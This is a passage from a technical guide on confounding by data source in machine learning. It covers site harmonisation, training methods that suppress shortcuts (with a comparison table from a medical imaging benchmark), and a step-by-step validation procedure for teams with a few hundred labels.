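The second row is invalid because it uses the test labels. The third is valid but removes much of the real signal along with the differences between sites. When Nieto and colleagues balanced the classes across sites, harmonisation was harmless but brought no meaningful improvement.

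PrettYharmonize harmonises each test item once for every possible label, as if that label were correct, and a second model combines the resulting predictions. When its developers tested it on simulated data with only site effects, it cut balanced accuracy from 75–83 per cent to 52–59 per cent, close to the correct value of 50 per cent. It left genuine signals almost intact.

Its results on real data are harder to interpret, because the test folds had the same link between source and target as the training folds. In the age task, each dataset covered a different age range. Judging by the published spreads, guessing the dataset's average age for everyone in it would give an error of about 3.5 years, lower than that of any method in the table. In the sepsis task, predicting the more common outcome at each hospital would be right for about 98 per cent of patients. A method could therefore improve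 its score by using the source, without becoming more useful elsewhere. Testing on left-out sites would have shown whether this happened.

Measuring the same items at every source avoids the problem. If two laboratories both test 20 reference samples, the difference between their readings estimates the offset between them, regardless of how their other samples are labelled. Nieto and colleagues mention scanning the same volunteers at each site, which is the equivalent for scanners, but note that this is costly and that equipment changes over time.

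The team must also decide what data users will have from a new source when they make predictions. If harmonisation needs the new laboratory's average, it cannot be applied to the first sample that arrives, and the prediction for one sample may change with the others in its batch. If a leave-source-out test calculates the adjustment from the whole left-out source, its result applies only to users who will have a similar batch.

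### Training methods that suppress the source

Some training methods are designed to stop a network from using a known confounder. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared several of them on three tasks. The confounder was line thickness when classifying digits as low or high, the patient's sex when detecting fluid around the lungs in X-rays, and an artificial image filter when detecting deposits in retinal scans. In each training set, the confounder matched the label in 95 per cent of images.

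Rebalancing repeats images from the rare combinations of task label and confounder until the two are no longer associated. Adversarial training penalises the network if a second classifier can predict the confounder from the network's features. The other methods give the task and the confounder separate sets of features and penalise statistical dependence between the sets, measured by distance correlation, mutual information or maximum mean discrepancy.

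The table gives the AUC, in per cent, on test sets with the link reversed. The last three columns give a simple classifier's accuracy in predicting the confounder from the task's features, where 50 per cent is chance.

| Method | Digits | X-rays | Retina | Thickness readable | Sex readable | Filter readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88 | 46 | 74 | 80 | 85 | 84 |
| Rebalancing | 97 | 84 | 90 | 84 | 67 | 80 |
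| Adversarial | 96 | 64 | 93 | 59 | 69 | 76 |
| Adversarial, rebalanced | 96 | 72 | 92 | 55 | 61 | 65 |
| Distance correlation | 92 | 49 | 88 | 64 | 76 | 77 |
| Distance correlation, rebalanced | 98 | 85 | 98 | 52 | 54 | 55 |
| Mutual information | 98 | 85 | 97 | 48 | 52 | 53 |
| Mutual information, rebalanced | 97 | 84 | 97 | 52 | 50 | 54 |
| Mean discrepancy | 91 | 49 | 82 | 72 | 82 | 88 |
| Mean discrepancy, rebalanced | 97 | 77 | 93 | 98 | 60 | 96 |

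Rebalancing alone achieved most of the improvement. Müller and Berens recommend combining it with distance correlation, but this added only a point on the digits and the X-rays, where results varied by 4 or 5 points between folds. The combination clearly helped only on the retinal scans, which had an artificial confounder. Mutual information did about as well without rebalancing but took far longer to train, 52 minutes on the X-rays compared with 3.

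The table also includes a network that hardly used an available shortcut. With mean discrepancy and rebalancing, line thickness could be read from the digit features 98 per cent of the time, yet the AUC on the reversed test set was 97 per cent.

These methods work only if the team already knows the confounder and has recorded it, and the benchmark used tens of thousands of images. With 300 labelled items and the same 95 per cent link, only 15 items would break the pattern. Rebalancing would repeat each of them about 19 times, and a network could memorise them. The methods also helped less when the link was weaker. On the digits, none helped substantially until more than 85 per cent of images followed the pattern.

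Suppressing source information in pathology models has had mixed results. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that further training against differences in stain and scanner made every model tested more robust across centres and barely changed how well its features separated the classes. PANDA-PLUS-Bench cites an earlier evaluation by Kömen and colleagues of 20 models, in which normalising the stains and correcting the representations for batch effects did not eliminate the drop in performance between centres.

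### A procedure for a few hundred labels

With a few hundred labels from two or three sources, a team can reasonably proceed in this order:

1. Write down the target population, then count the items for each combination of source and label. If a combination is empty or nearly so, spend any remaining budget on filling it before trying a correction method.
2. Remove duplicates and group relatives across all the sources.
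3. Choose one or two simple models and fix their settings from earlier work where possible. Put every fitted preprocessing step inside the folds.
4. Run grouped cross-validation on the pooled data, and also leave out each source in turn. Use the result that matches the target population as the main estimate.
5. On the same folds, test a model that always gives the more common label, a metadata-only model and, if possible, one with the relevant content removed.
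6. Train a source classifier within each class, with shuffled source names as a control. If it succeeds, check the main model's error for each combination of source and label.
7. If those errors suggest a shortcut, try weighting the combinations equally. Judge the result on left-out sources, or on the balanced mixture if there are too few, and count this as part of model selection.
8. If each source is large enough, compare training on the same source, the others and all of them, to see whether a high error comes from a difficult source or poor transfer.
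9. Train the final model on all the data, using the procedure already tested.

The team should report the counts from step 1, how it found duplicates and relatives, which steps it fitted inside the folds, the baselines, and any unsuccessful corrections. It should give sensitivity, specificity and the number of test items separately for each source. If every positive came from one laboratory, the team should state that it cannot tell from its data whether the model recognises the positives or the laboratory.
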